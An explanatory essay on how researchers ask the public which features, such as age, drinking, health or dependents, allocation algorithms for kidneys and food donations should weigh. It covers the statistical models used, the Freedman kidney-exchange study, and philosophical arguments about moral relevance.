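# Asking the Public Which Features Should Count in Moral Decisions Made by Algorithms

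## How people are asked which features should count

Some algorithms help decide who receives something scarce, such as a donor kidney or a delivery of surplus food. Researchers have asked members of the public, and sometimes the people these algorithms affect, which facts about a person or situation an algorithm should take into account. In a typical question, two patients need a kidney and only one kidney is available. One patient is 30 years old, had one alcoholic drink a month before diagnosis, and has no other major health problems. The other is 70, had five drinks a day, and has skin cancer in remission. Who should get the kidney? Freedman, Schaich Borg and colleagues (2020) asked 289 people this question and 27 others like it in *Adapting a Kidney Exchange Algorithm to Align with Human Values*.

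The question gives three facts about each patient. It leaves out whether either of them has small children, how long each has been waiting, and how many extra years each could expect from a transplant. A participant who thinks waiting time should settle the matter can't answer on that basis, and nobody reading the answers will learn that she held that view. Someone therefore has to choose which facts participants will see before asking them who should get the kidney.

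A feature is a property that the decision could depend on, such as age (health economists say "attribute"). Its levels are the values it takes in the study, here 30 and 70. A profile is the short description of a patient, group or option that participants read, and it gives one level for each feature. The menu is the full set of features, levels and possible answers that a study gives its participants. A weight is a number that measures how strongly a feature affects the decision. The whole exercise has five steps.

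1. List the features. Somebody decides which properties of a patient, a charity or a crash the questions will mention.
2. Fix the levels. "Age" becomes 30 or 70, and "drinking" becomes one drink a month or five a day.
3. Collect judgments. Participants choose between profiles, or state outright how much each feature should count.
4. Estimate the weights. A statistical model turns the choices into numbers.
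5. Combine people's views. A vote, an average or a pooled estimate yields one ranking that an algorithm can use.

Not every published method asks people which features should count. *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making* (Noothigattu, Gaikwad and colleagues, 2017) describes four steps for automating ethical decisions, all of which take the features as given: collect comparisons from voters, learn a model of each voter, summarise those models in a single one, and apply a voting rule when a dilemma comes up.

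Three well-known exercises differ first in who wrote the list of features. In the one on kidney allocation, participants proposed the features themselves, which makes it an open list. Freedman and colleagues asked 100 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, to name four features that an allocation policy morally ought to consider and four that it ought not to. The researchers sorted the answers into categories and built their questions from the three most popular.

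In *WeBuildAI*, Lee, Kusbit and colleagues (2019) worked with 412 Food Rescue, a nonprofit that passes surplus food from shops and other donors to charities. To choose the features, they started with the factors that its donors, volunteers, recipient organisations and staff had mentioned in an earlier study, then kept the eight that came up most often and had reliable data.

In *The Moral Machine experiment*, Awad, Dsouza and colleagues (2018) wrote a fixed list of nine factors for car crashes themselves, including age, the number of lives at stake and whether pedestrians were crossing legally. Their website generated accidents from these factors, and visitors clicked on the outcome they preferred, 39.61 million times in all.

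### Choosing between two profiles

Most of these studies collect judgments by pairwise comparison, which asks people which of two profiles should be favoured. This is easy for laypeople, who may not know what number to put on a year of age but can usually say which of two patients they would pick. Lee and colleagues' participants answered pairwise questions, and those who went on to a second session also wrote their own scoring rule, giving points to each factor.

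A pairwise comparison is a forced choice when it has no option for "treat them equally" or "I cannot decide". Freedman and colleagues used forced choices, as did the Moral Machine. Bigman and Gray (2020), in *Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles*, attribute the public's apparent preference for treating lives unequally in the Moral Machine to this format. Zilberstein, Anagnostides and colleagues (2026), in *Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization and Application to Aligning Heart Transplantation*, added a third answer, "too close to call".

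They also had participants compare two versions of the whole transplant system rather than two patients. Each version is described by six results, such as the average life years gained per donor heart and the share of waiting patients who survive a year. The argument for this approach is that choosing between patient A and patient B requires people to design the mechanism, when their views are about what it should achieve. Clinical experts helped to draw up the six objectives, so this is also a fixed list, but of objectives rather than patient features.

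The number of possible questions grows quickly with the number of features and levels. Three features with two levels each make eight profiles and 28 pairs, few enough for every participant in the kidney study to answer all of them. *Towards Cognitively-Faithful Decision-Making Models to Improve AI Alignment* (2025) uses data from another kidney survey, which has four features with three levels each, such as 0, 1 or 2 dependents and 1, 2 or 3 decades of life gained. These make 81 profiles and 3,240 pairs. With a dozen features, as Awad and colleagues point out, there are millions of possible scenarios. Participants then see a small sample, and a model has to predict their answers to the rest.

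### From choices to scores

What comes back from a set of pairwise comparisons is a pile of counts: so many people picked this patient over that one. The Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952, turns the counts into one positive score per profile. It treats each comparison as a contest, in which a profile with score $p_i$ beats a profile with score $p_j$ with probability

$$P(i \text{ beats } j) = \frac{p_i}{p_i + p_j}$$

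Freedman and colleagues illustrate this with three imaginary patients, a, b and c, and 100 answers about each pair. If we set a's score at 1.00, the best-fitting scores for b and c are 0.57 and 0.40. The formula then gives back predicted win rates:

| Pair | Share of participants who chose the first patient | Prediction from the scores |
|---|---|---|
| a against b | 0.63 | 1.00 / (1.00 + 0.57) ≈ 0.64 |
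| a against c | 0.72 | 1.00 / (1.00 + 0.40) ≈ 0.71 |
| b against c | 0.58 | 0.57 / (0.57 + 0.40) ≈ 0.59 |

The predictions are slightly off because only two scores can be adjusted to match three shares. The score of a is set to 1.00 by convention. Multiplying all three scores by ten would not change any prediction, so only the ratios between them are meaningful. The ratio of a to b is 1.00/0.57, or about 1.75, which corresponds to odds of 7 to 4 in favour of a.

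The scores measure how reliably people prefer one profile to another. A ratio of 1.75 therefore doesn't mean that a is worth 1.75 times as much as b. Noothigattu and colleagues give the example of a young patient whom people prefer to an old one with probability 0.9. The ratio of the scores is then nine to one, but it doesn't follow that society values the young patient nine times as highly. If every participant slightly favoured the younger patient, that patient would win every comparison and the ratio would go to infinity, even though nobody held a strong preference. Freedman and colleagues are careful about this distinction in practice, and use their scores only to break ties between plans that give the same number of people a transplant.

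A 63 to 37 split could arise because 63 people firmly prefer a and 37 firmly prefer b, or because all 100 are wavering. The model also does not specify which, and pooled counts for a single pair look the same either way.

### From scores to weights

A separate score for every profile works when there are eight profiles. It is no help with a ninth, say a patient of 50. For that the model needs to know what each feature contributes, and the usual choice is a linear utility:

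$$u(x) = \beta \cdot x = \beta_1 x_1 + \beta_2 x_2 + \dots + \beta_d x_d$$

Here $x$ lists the levels of one profile and $\beta$ lists the weights, one for each of the $d$ features. The link to Bradley-Terry is short. Let each profile's score be $e^{u(x)}$, put that into the formula above, and take logarithms. The result is the version that Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, use for their own kidney survey:

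$$\ln \frac{P(\text{choose } A)}{P(\text{choose } B)} = \sum_F \beta_F \,(A_F - B_F)$$

So $\beta_F$ is how much the log-odds of choosing a patient rise when that patient has one more unit of feature F and the two patients are otherwise alike. Suppose, for illustration, that the weight on dependents is 0.7. Since $e^{0.7}$ is about 2, one extra dependent doubles the odds, moving two patients from 50-50 to about 67-33. If the weight on daily drinks is −0.35, two extra drinks a day exactly offset one extra dependent. A linear utility fixes this rate of exchange for all patients, so an extra daily drink counts as much against a 30-year-old as against a 70-year-old.

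Lee and colleagues, like Noothigattu and colleagues, use a closely related model, the Thurstone-Mosteller model. In it, each profile's utility varies randomly around $\beta \cdot x$, following a normal distribution, and the participant picks the profile with the higher utility. The weights mean much the same thing, but they are measured relative to the size of this random variation.

Zilberstein and colleagues rescale each person's weights to sum to one, because doubling every weight leaves the ranking of all options unchanged. In the Bradley-Terry version, however, doubling the weights makes the predicted choices more lopsided. A participant who answers erratically will therefore get smaller raw weights than one who has the same priorities but answers more consistently. This makes it risky to compare one person's raw weight of 0.7 with another's 0.4, but much safer to compare the ratios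 between each person's own weights.

Researchers use a linear utility mostly because more flexible forms require people to answer too many questions. Zilberstein and colleagues prove that if preferences can take any form in which more of a good thing is never worse, finding the best outcome for just two people can require an amount of information that grows exponentially with the number of objectives. With a linear utility and six objectives, their participants needed about 40 questions each. The convenience of the linear form doesn't show whether people actually make moral judgments by adding up features in this way.

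### Putting many people together

Freedman and colleagues fit a single Bradley-Terry model to all 8,092 answers, combining the answers and producing the estimate in one step, without modeling any individual. Zilberstein and colleagues estimate weights for each of 26 people and then take the mean.

Lee and colleagues combine the individual models' rankings of the options using a voting method called the Borda rule. With three options, first place in a ranking earns two points, second place one and last place none. Suppose one model ranks the options a, b, c and another ranks them b, c, a. Option a gets 2 points, b gets 3 and c gets 1, so b wins, although the first model ranked a highest.

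Voting by model requires a decent model of each voter, which takes more answers than people casually give. A Moral Machine session has 13 scenarios. *Proportional Aggregation of Preferences for Sequential Decision Making* (2023) says this is too few to model individuals accurately, so it fits one model per country and has those models vote. This is a sensible solution, but it makes the voters countries rather than individuals.

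### What the menu settles in advance

The choice of features and levels limits what people's answers can reveal. In the formula for the log odds, each weight multiplies a difference, $A_F - B_F$. If the profiles never mention a feature, there is no difference to multiply, so no set of answers can reveal its weight. Keswani and colleagues drew on transplant practice and earlier studies to pick eight features for their profiles, including years on the waiting list. Freedman and colleagues' profiles have three features, and waiting time isn't one of them. Because this older study didn't ask its 289 participants about waiting time, its results can't show whether they would give it any weight.

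The levels chosen for each feature have a similar but smaller effect. If the only ages are 30 and 70, the data contain just one comparison of young with old. They can't show whether a participant gives every year a little weight or cares only whether the patient is past 65, and a linear utility function will fit the same straight line in both cases.

The range of a feature's levels also affects its weight. Lee and colleagues rescaled every feature to run from 0 to 1 so that they could rank the features by the size of their weights. Each weight therefore measures the effect of crossing the feature's entire range. Suppose a volunteer thinks ten extra minutes of driving are exactly offset by ten percentage points more poverty in the neighbourhood that receives the food. If driving time runs from 0 to 60 minutes and the poverty rate from 0 to 60 percent, their weights are equal in size. If driving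 time runs to 120 minutes instead, its weight is twice as large, though the volunteer's preferences haven't changed. Lee and colleagues took their ranges from real-world data, which is probably the best available choice because the weights then at least describe importance across the cases the service actually handles. But a ranking of "what people care about most" still depends on those ranges.

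Researchers sometimes leave a feature out on purpose. Freedman and colleagues observe that the algorithm might have learned to take race into account if their patient descriptions had included it, and that leaving it out prevents this. They add that subtler forms of bias remain possible.

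## What it means for a feature to be morally relevant

When a participant picks the 30-year-old over the 70-year-old, researchers learn that age made a difference to her answer, but not whether it should make a difference to who gets the kidney. A feature is morally relevant to a decision if it gives a reason for or against favouring someone, even if other reasons outweigh it. Philosophers call a reason that counts but can be outweighed a pro tanto reason, and most reasons in this field are of this kind. A patient's youth may count in her favour even if the kidney should go to an older patient in more urgent need.

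### Prediction, weight, permission and proxies

A feature can predict people's choices without being a good reason for them. Freedman and colleagues showed each pair of patients in one order to half their participants and in the reverse order to the other half, in case people tend to pick whoever appears at the top. If people do, an accurate model of their answers has to include screen position, but nobody thinks a patient should get a kidney because of it. A feature that participants overlook won't predict their choices, but it may still be a good reason to choose one patient over another.

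A feature is either morally relevant or not, but relevant features can carry different weights. Two people who agree that dependents count may disagree about whether having a child should offset one year of a rival patient's life expectancy or ten. Brock, in *Separate spheres and indirect benefits*, allows that health systems might give economic gains some weight, but less than gains in health, and he sees no principled way to say how much less. A pooled weight of zero does not prove that a feature is irrelevant, or even that participants think it is, since half of them may have counted it for the patient and half against.

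Some features give a reason that an institution arguably shouldn't act on. If a disability will shorten a patient's life after a transplant, the kidney would do less good, which seems to be a reason to give it to someone else. In *Cost-Effectiveness and Disability Discrimination*, Brock (2009) examines how ranking treatments by cost-effectiveness can push disabled patients below otherwise similar ones, and he considers the objection that this implies their lives have less value. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Disability and Health Care Rationing* ends in a dilemma, because ignoring disability seems irrational and unfair, while counting it raises problems with no apparent solution. An institution may also be permitted to act on a feature that isn't morally relevant. For example, a hospital that draws lots may act on ticket numbers, although holding ticket 14 doesn't make anyone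 a better candidate.

A proxy matters only for what it suggests about another feature. For example, the disability-adjusted life year, a measure of how much harm a disease does, originally gave extra weight to years in the middle of life, mainly because children and old people generally depend on people of that age. Age was a proxy for supporting others. Brock points out that the designers had said they would distinguish people only by age and sex, but their use of age also counted the effects of illness on third parties.

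### Basic and derivative relevance

A feature has basic relevance if it gives a reason in its own right. It has derivative relevance if the reason comes from something else that it causes or indicates, so a proxy has derivative relevance at best. One way to tell the two apart is to imagine already knowing about that other thing and check whether the feature still gives a reason. If the designers of the disability-adjusted life year had known exactly how many people each patient supported, their rationale would have given them no further reason to consider age.

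Age can be morally relevant only as a sign of something else. A person might favour a 30-year-old over an older patient for a transplant because the younger patient probably has more years to gain. Age is then a derivative feature, and that person should favour the older patient instead on learning that the 30-year-old has another illness and will live only a few years.

Another person favours the 30-year-old because she has had less of her life. The health economist Alan Williams developed this idea as the "fair innings" argument, which holds that everyone is entitled to a normal span of health, usually put at about 70 years. Williams (1997), in *Intergenerational Equity*, describes the feeling that anyone who falls short of this span has been cheated, while anyone who goes beyond it is "living on borrowed time". A patient who dies at 30 is 40 years short, and a patient of 70 has had the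 full span. The 30-year-old's complaint is based on how few years she has had, not how many she stands to gain. Even here, age isn't quite the basic feature, because the entitlement is to healthy life, and a 30-year-old who has been ill since birth has had less of it than her age suggests.

If the fair innings argument aims to help people who have had less, it isn't obvious why only health should count. Brock raises this question for anyone who gives priority to the worse off, and he thinks the presumption favours looking at people's lives as a whole. Seventy healthy years in poverty may be worse than sixty comfortable ones. A cut-off at 70 is also awkward if we take it literally, since it treats patients of 69 and 71 differently but patients of 71 and 95 alike. A defender could instead let priority decline gradually with age. Williams presents fair innings as one of several principles of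 equity that may have to be traded off against efficiency, which makes the argument easier to accept but leaves open how much weight it should have.

Heavy drinking can also count against a patient for different reasons. A participant may expect the transplant to do less well in someone who had five drinks a day, which is a concern about prognosis that a good medical report could answer. Or she may think that people who bring an illness on themselves have a weaker claim to a scarce organ, which is a judgment about responsibility that a good prognosis wouldn't address. The study's wording fits both reasons. Freedman and colleagues chose alcohol as a potentially controllable behaviour that can contribute to kidney disease, but the profiles don't say whether drinking caused this patient's disease. A participant might also simply disapprove of heavy drinkers, and she would choose the same answer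 as the other two.

### Whether dependents or social contribution may count

In 1962 a Seattle hospital opened the world's first outpatient dialysis clinic. It had room for 17 patients, and about 10,000 Americans were dying of kidney failure each year. A committee chose among the candidates whom doctors had judged suitable. According to *Are Indirect Benefits Relevant to Health Care Allocation Decisions?* (du Toit and Millum, 2016), the committee turned away anyone over 45 or unable to pay, then favoured parents, the educated, the employed and people able to help others. By contrast, under the rules that du Toit and Millum describe, the United Network for Organ Sharing distributes donor organs in the United States based on medical condition, waiting time and distance from the organ.

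Nobody in this dispute denies that children suffer when a parent dies. The question is whether their suffering should affect who gets the treatment.

Brock splits that question in two with a pair of odd examples. In one, a medicine would cure either of two patients, but it would also give one of them great wisdom, which benefits her directly but isn't a health benefit. In the other, one of the patients is a surgeon who will go on to save five lives, so curing the surgeon would indirectly benefit other people's health. Most real benefits of saving a parent or a worker are both indirect and unrelated to health, so someone who argues against counting them may be objecting to either property.

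The argument for counting indirect and non-health benefits is that they are as real as direct health benefits. If consequences matter at all, we should presume that they all do, and anyone who wants to exclude some needs to explain why.

One explanation is the idea of separate spheres, which Brock associates with the philosophers Michael Walzer and Frances Kamm. On this view, each social activity has its own purpose, and that purpose settles the proper grounds for distributing its goods. Votes go to citizens and punishment to the guilty. The purpose of health care is health, so medical care goes to people who need it and can benefit. A patient's job has no bearing on her need or on how well treatment will work, so it should play no part in the decision.

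Brock doesn't think the purpose of health care is fixed in this way. He thinks it depends on what the people who provide and use the system take it to be for. Germany, for example, set up its system in the nineteenth century partly to strengthen the state with a healthier workforce. Patients sometimes turn down the treatment that would do most for their health because other things matter more to them. In *The Case for Valuing Non-Health and Indirect Benefits*, Persad and du Toit (2019) object to inferring how health care should be distributed from what it is for. Drug makers developed thalidomide as a sedative, and doctors later found that it treats cancer; its original purpose is no argument against using it that way. They add that health may be a different kind of good from money or education without being a more important one. Even if both premises hold, they don't exclude every indirect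 benefit. If a sick child will die without her father's care, her death is a loss of health and so falls within the sphere of health care.

The argument from fairness is stronger. It relies on a distinction Brock takes from John Broome between a claim, which is something we owe to the person herself, and any other reason for giving her something.

1. A patient's medical need gives her a claim to treatment.
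2. Patients with equal needs have equal claims.
3. The good that her recovery would do for other people may be a reason to treat her, but it isn't something we owe to her, so it doesn't strengthen her claim.
4. When we can't meet every one of several equal claims, fairness requires giving each an equal chance.
5. It is therefore unfair to favour a patient because she has a job or children.

Under the third premise, the good done to others may be a reason. Social contribution would then be relevant by the definition above, and the complaint is that acting on it wrongs somebody. Brock accepts this and thinks the benefits to others could sometimes be large enough to justify the unfairness.

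The same premise also assumes that the patients are the only people with claims. Du Toit and Millum test this with two patients, C and D, who need the same life-saving treatment. D has a sick child who will die unless D survives to look after her. All three have an equal interest in not dying, so Du Toit and Millum think fairness requires counting the child's interest too.

Brock's treatment of the surgeon case makes it fairly clear what he would say here. He holds that everyone whose life is at stake has an equal claim, and that fairness requires giving each side a chance in proportion to its numbers. With C on one side and D and her child on the other, C would get one chance in three. So even on Brock's view the child changes the odds, though she doesn't settle the matter. Du Toit and Millum reply that any remaining complaint C has is about numbers, not indirectness. C would have just as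 much to complain about if the same dose could either save C or be split in half to save both D and the child directly.

Most dependents would lose a parent rather than their own lives if the patient died. It is harder to say whether that loss gives a child a claim of her own on a kidney. An employer's saving on sick pay pretty clearly gives the employer no such claim.

Kamm raises another objection, which Brock also discusses, that we treat unemployed patients merely as means if we pass over them only because treating them brings no economic gain. Du Toit and Millum answer with the example of a sweatshop owner who gives his workers a break only because they then sew more clothes. The workers' interests play no part in his decision, whereas an allocation that counts indirect benefits still counts each patient's own survival, whether or not anyone else gains from it. It therefore doesn't seem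 to treat patients merely as means.

Brock thinks that whether indirect, non-health benefits should count depends on who is deciding. Legislators dividing money between hospitals and highways should consider economic effects, because the economy is part of their job. A doctor choosing between two patients should ignore them, partly because patients need to trust that their doctor is committed to their care. Indirect benefits are also hard to estimate, and people may let prejudice affect their estimates, for instance by undervaluing work in the home, which is mostly done by women. An allocation algorithm has features of both cases. Officials set its weights as a general policy, but the algorithm then uses them to choose between individual patients, which is where Brock thinks the case for ignoring indirect benefits is strongest.

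### Benefits too small to count

Even if benefits to third parties count, some may be too small to matter when lives are at stake. Kamm (1998), in *Are There Irrelevant Utilities?*, asks when we should disregard a lesser good in choosing between equal numbers of lives. Cohen (2012), in *Rationing, Irrelevant Utilities, and Inter vs. Intrapersonal distribution*, describes Kamm's main example. A and B will both die without a serum, and there is enough to save only one of them. A needs slightly less, so saving A would leave a few drops to cure C's sore throat. Kamm thinks it would be unjust to choose A for that reason. She thinks we should draw lots, even if the leftover serum could cure a million sore throats, but that saving C's leg could count.

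A sore throat ordinarily gives a doctor a good reason to help. In Kamm's terms, it is an irrelevant utility here because of what it competes with. The same feature can therefore be relevant in one decision and irrelevant in another, and a list of features drawn up without specifying what is at stake will not reflect this.

In *How to Count Sore Throats*, Bourguignon and Mossé argue that the sore throat shouldn't break the tie because B would lose the 50% chance of living that a coin toss offers, and no number of sore throats could outweigh that chance. On their account, a benefit may break a tie between two lives only if it is the kind that could weigh against a 50% chance of survival. A paralysed leg might therefore decide between two lives, even though no number of paralysed legs could outweigh a life. The argument is less clear for larger groups. If only one of a million people can be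 saved, each has only a one-in-a-million chance to lose, and it's no longer obvious that a sore throat weighs less than that.

Broome objects that we accept such trades all the time. Britain's National Health Service hands out millions of painkillers for headaches, and because its budget is fixed, somebody's life goes unsaved. USC Gould's *Questions for Frances Kamm* (2006), a list of questions for a law and philosophy seminar, makes a similar point: we might find it acceptable to develop a cure for sore throats even if one or two people might die in the process. A defender can answer that a health budget spreads small risks over people who will mostly also get the headaches, whereas the serum case takes an even chance of life from B to benefit a stranger. Cohen's own puzzle makes this answer harder to accept. He thinks a person could reasonably buy insurance that covered headache pills for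 life but not an expensive life-saving transplant, and he asks why small benefits should count when we choose for ourselves but not when we choose between people.

If Kamm is right, having dependents and contributing to society should be treated differently. Losing a parent is much closer to losing a leg than to having a sore throat, so it could plausibly break a tie. But an ordinary worker's economic contribution, as du Toit and Millum observe, mostly reaches a very large number of people in tiny amounts, so Kamm's principle would exclude it. A surgeon or a vaccine maker would be an exception because the benefit to each person is large, although Kamm has other objections to counting what the surgeon does. This matters particularly for Freedman and colleagues' tie-breaking weights, because the forced choices behind them did not allow a coin toss.

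### The contrast test

Many of these arguments compare two cases that differ in only one feature to see whether the verdict changes. Du Toit and Millum start with C and D in equal need, so that neither has a stronger claim, and then add D's child. To find out why the child matters, they vary her illness. In one version she has cystic fibrosis, the disease that the scarce drug cures, and in the other she has a different fatal condition. They find D's claim equally strong in both versions, and conclude that it makes no difference whether the benefit to the child matches the purpose of the drug.

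The test can separate the two readings of age:

| Choice between two patients | If only years to gain count | If only years already lived count |
|---|---|---|
| Aged 30 or 70, nothing else known | The 30-year-old | The 30-year-old |
| Aged 30 or 70, each with 10 years to gain | No difference | The 30-year-old |
| Aged 30 with 5 years to gain, or 70 with 15 | The 70-year-old | The 30-year-old |

The top row doesn't distinguish the two views, because changing the age also changes what participants will assume about life expectancy. The middle row holds life expectancy constant, so anyone who still favours the 30-year-old must think age matters for some other reason. That reason needn't be fair innings. They might think younger patients are more likely to have small children, and another pair of cases would have to hold that constant too. For drinking, the equivalent is to give both patients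 the same prognosis, then compare a heavy drinker whose drinking caused the disease with a heavy drinker who inherited it.

If two cases differ in only one feature, and the correct verdicts on them differ, then that feature makes a moral difference in that pair, though it may not matter in other cases. Comparing the cases doesn't establish that the verdicts are correct. A survey can show that people's verdicts change with the feature, which is evidence about what they think matters.

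An unchanged verdict is harder to interpret. If one patient would gain 30 years of life and the other would gain one, adding that the second patient has a child may not change the verdict, because the child counts but not enough to outweigh the difference in years. Starting from a tie helps, since the feature then has nothing to outweigh. But on Kamm's view, curing the sore throat doesn't break a tie either, even though it is a good thing to do.

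### What people may mean by "this ought to count"

Freedman and colleagues asked for features that a kidney policy "morally ought to take into account". Suppose four people answer "dependents". One thinks that a child's need for her mother is a reason to save the mother. Another feels warmer towards parents and would rather they lived, but does not think anyone else has to agree. A third believes that parents look after themselves better and that their new kidneys will last longer. The fourth is thinking about what a hospital may reasonably ask about a patient, which includes whether she has children but not what her religion is.

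The first answer is a reason, the second a preference, the third a prediction about outcomes, and the fourth a view about what an institution should be allowed to consider. These differences matter at least as much when people say that a feature should not count. Someone who wants criminal records left out may think that a past conviction has no bearing on who should live, or she may think that it has some bearing but that no hospital should be trusted to judge it. The researchers would record both answers the same way. Transplant records could disprove only the prediction about parents and their kidneys, and if they did, the person who made it would have no reason left for putting dependents on the list.

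## Features proposed by the public: the kidney exchange study

Many people who need a kidney have a friend or relative who is willing to donate one but whose blood or tissue type is incompatible with theirs. A kidney exchange lets these patients trade donors. In the simplest trade, donor A gives a kidney to patient B, and donor B gives one to patient A. Freedman and colleagues used the public's views to adjust the algorithm that arranges such trades.

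Larger trades work in a loop, or cycle, in which each donor's kidney goes to the next patient. Surgeons do all the transplants in a cycle at the same time, since a donor could otherwise back out once their own friend had a kidney. Exchanges therefore keep cycles short, typically two to four pairs. Some exchanges also run chains, which start with a donor who gives a kidney without asking for one in return. The algorithm has to pick cycles and chains without using any pair twice, usually with the aim of giving transplants to as many patients as possible. Once the rules allow cycles of three pairs, the problem is NP-hard, meaning nobody knows a method that solves every large case quickly. Exchanges in the United States, Britain and the Netherlands rely on optimisation software.

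Sometimes two possible sets of exchanges produce the same number of transplants. Suppose that in pairs 1 and 3, the patient has blood type B and the donor has type A, while in pair 2 the patient has type A and the donor has type B. Pair 2 can trade with pair 1 or pair 3, but not both, so two patients get kidneys and one does not. An algorithm that only counts transplants scores both options equally, so details of the software determine whether patient 1 or patient 3 gets a kidney.

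Most working exchanges also use weights set by a committee. According to Freedman and colleagues, the American exchange's weights depend on many factors, including which hospital registered the pair and whether the patient has ever donated an organ. They say that committees often choose these weights in an opaque and ad hoc way. They proposed asking the public instead, first for the features that should count and then for judgments about patients who differ in them.

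### Naming the features

The 100 online workers in the first survey read a short description of the waiting list for kidneys from strangers and imagined a country writing a new policy for it. They then listed their four features for and four against. The survey took nine minutes on average.

Freedman (2017), in *Adapting a Kidney Exchange Algorithm to Incorporate Human Values*, an undergraduate thesis on the same data, prints the whole questionnaire. It shows that participants also wrote down why each feature should or shouldn't count. Those explanations could have shown what people had in mind when they named dependents, for example, but the thesis and the later articles give only the number of mentions:

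| Category | What it covers | Ought to count | Ought not to count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age | How old the patient is | 80 | 10 |
| Behavioural health | Diet, exercise, drinking, drug use | 53 | 5 |
| General health | Illnesses unrelated to the kidneys, such as cancer | 44 | 9 |
| Dependents | Children or others who rely on the patient | 18 | 5 |
| Criminal record | Whether the patient has one | 9 | 4 |
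| Expected future | Length and quality of life after surgery | 8 | 1 |
| Societal contribution | What the patient has done for society | 7 | 3 |
| Attitude | Mental health and readiness for surgery | 6 | 0 |

Freedman and colleagues describe the numbers as participants in one place and responses in another, so it isn't entirely clear whether a person who wrote "smoking" in one box and "drinking" in another was counted once or twice under behavioural health.

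### What the researchers still decided

The open question was meant to keep the experimenters' own views out of the list, but they still had to make several decisions, starting with how to word it. Participants read that some people might want the policy to take age into account and would therefore write "age" in one of the boxes. Freedman and colleagues acknowledge that this probably raised the count for age. They wanted an example that would steer people towards specific facts about individual patients, and chose age because it had come up often in informal trials and kidney policy already made some use of it.

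The "ought not" question also used age as its example, so the example alone doesn't easily explain why 80 participants said age should count and only 10 said it shouldn't. But participants answered the "ought" question first, and those who had just said age should count were unlikely to say the opposite on the next page. Only about 20 people were therefore likely to name age as a feature to ignore, and 10 of them did. Opposition to using age may well have been more common than the table suggests.

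Next, two people independently sorted the answers into categories and settled their disagreements by discussion. Freedman reports that nearly all the disagreements arose because one coder had started using a new category partway through. This is a normal way to code free text, but how broad a category is affects its rank. "Behavioural health" combines drinking, drugs, diet and exercise. If the coders had counted these separately, some or all might have ranked below dependents, which had 18 mentions.

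The researchers also discarded many answers: those that made no sense, features they assumed the official algorithm already used, and every category that people had mostly put under "ought not". Their only example of a feature already in use is medical compatibility between patient and donor. They would presumably have dropped waiting time for the same reason, so the table can't show whether people thought it important. They kept age, although existing policy already used it to some extent.

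The table contains 225 answers in favour of using a feature and 37 against. If everybody filled in all four boxes for each question, each question received at least 400 answers. Counting people instead of answers may explain some of the gap, but it can't explain most of it on the "ought not" side, where over 90% of the expected answers are missing. Freedman and colleagues say that most participants found race unacceptable as a basis for priority, but the table has no row for race, so readers can't see how many people named it.

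The largest decision was to keep only three categories, which the researchers justified by the sharp drop from 44 mentions of general health to 18 of dependents. A short list keeps the second survey manageable, but the number of mentions measures how readily a feature comes to mind, not how many people would approve of using it. If the ranking had used the ratio of favourable to unfavourable mentions, "attitude" (6 to 0) and "expected future" (8 to 1) would have ranked above general health (44 to 9), although ratios based on so few answers are not very reliable.

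The thesis conflates these two things when it says that 69% of respondents wanted criminal records included and 31% wanted them left out. Those percentages come from 9 and 4 mentions. At least 87 of the 100 participants didn't mention criminal records at all, and we don't know what they would have said. The later article is more careful, and suggests that perhaps 30 people would have said yes if asked directly, but that few thought of criminal records while considering a health policy.

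Finally, the researchers turned each broad category into two concrete levels, with drinking representing behavioural health and skin cancer in remission representing general health. Freedman explains that the younger patient is 30 rather than 20 so that the heavy drinker wouldn't also be breaking American drinking laws. The profiles specify drinking "prior to diagnosis" because patients who drink afterwards lose their place on the list. The researchers chose skin cancer because it is familiar, may or may not be fatal, and is unrelated to the kidneys.

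These choices are sensible but quite far from what participants wrote. A person who typed "takes care of herself" may have been thinking of exercise, but her answer helped justify a question about alcohol. The difference in drinking is also very large, at roughly 150 drinks a month against one, whereas the cancer patient is already in remission. Freedman and colleagues warn that other behaviours and illnesses might give a different result.

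### Choosing between eight patients

Freedman and colleagues recruited 289 new workers for the second survey and showed them the 28 pairs of patients in random order. They told the workers that both patients in each pair had joined the list at the same time, came from the same neighbourhood and were compatible with the kidney. Telling workers that waiting times were equal was better than leaving them to guess.

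The next table gives the share of comparisons that each patient won and two sets of Bradley-Terry scores. The direct scores come from a model that treats each profile separately. The three-weight scores come from a model with one weight for each feature.

| Patient | Share of comparisons won | Direct score | Three-weight score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30, light drinker, healthy | 94.0% | 1.000 | 1.000 |
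| 30, light drinker, cancer | 76.8% | 0.236 | 0.291 |
| 30, heavy drinker, healthy | 63.2% | 0.103 | 0.132 |
| 70, light drinker, healthy | 56.1% | 0.070 | 0.089 |
| 30, heavy drinker, cancer | 43.5% | 0.036 | 0.038 |
| 70, light drinker, cancer | 36.3% | 0.024 | 0.026 |
| 70, heavy drinker, healthy | 23.7% | 0.011 | 0.012 |
| 70, heavy drinker, cancer | 6.4% | 0.003 | 0.003 |

The last column differs from the published one. Both the 2018 conference paper by Freedman and colleagues and the 2020 journal article list the patients by popularity, but they appear to print the three-weight scores in order of profile number. In a model with one weight per feature, each drawback multiplies the score by a fixed amount. If cancer gives 0.291 and heavy drinking gives 0.132, both together must give 0.291 × 0.132, or 0.038, but the published table has 0.089. Moving each score to the row for its profile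 number makes every product correct. The printed rows would imply that cancer counted more than drinking, the opposite of what participants' choices suggest. The error doesn't affect the rest of the study, because the simulations used the direct scores.

With the rows corrected, being 70 multiplies a patient's score by 0.089, heavy drinking by 0.132 and cancer by 0.291. Age therefore lowers the score most and cancer least.

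The thesis gives the count for every pair, and these counts are more informative than the scores. When two patients differed only in drinking, between 270 and 280 of the 289 participants chose the light drinker. When they differed only in age, between 267 and 275 chose the 30-year-old. So participants agreed, if anything, slightly more about drinking than about age. But when the choice was between a healthy 30-year-old who drank heavily and a healthy 70-year-old who hardly drank, 180 people chose the younger patient and 109 the older. More people put age first, but a large minority put drinking first, and a single pooled weight for each feature does not show that division.

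The closest result came when age favoured one patient and both other features favoured the other. Participants split almost evenly, with 151 choosing a 30-year-old heavy drinker with cancer in remission and 138 choosing a healthy 70-year-old who rarely drank. However, an algorithm using the scores would favour the 70-year-old, whose score was higher (0.070 against 0.036). A patient's ranking depends on the choices made against all seven other patients, so it can go against the majority in a particular pair.

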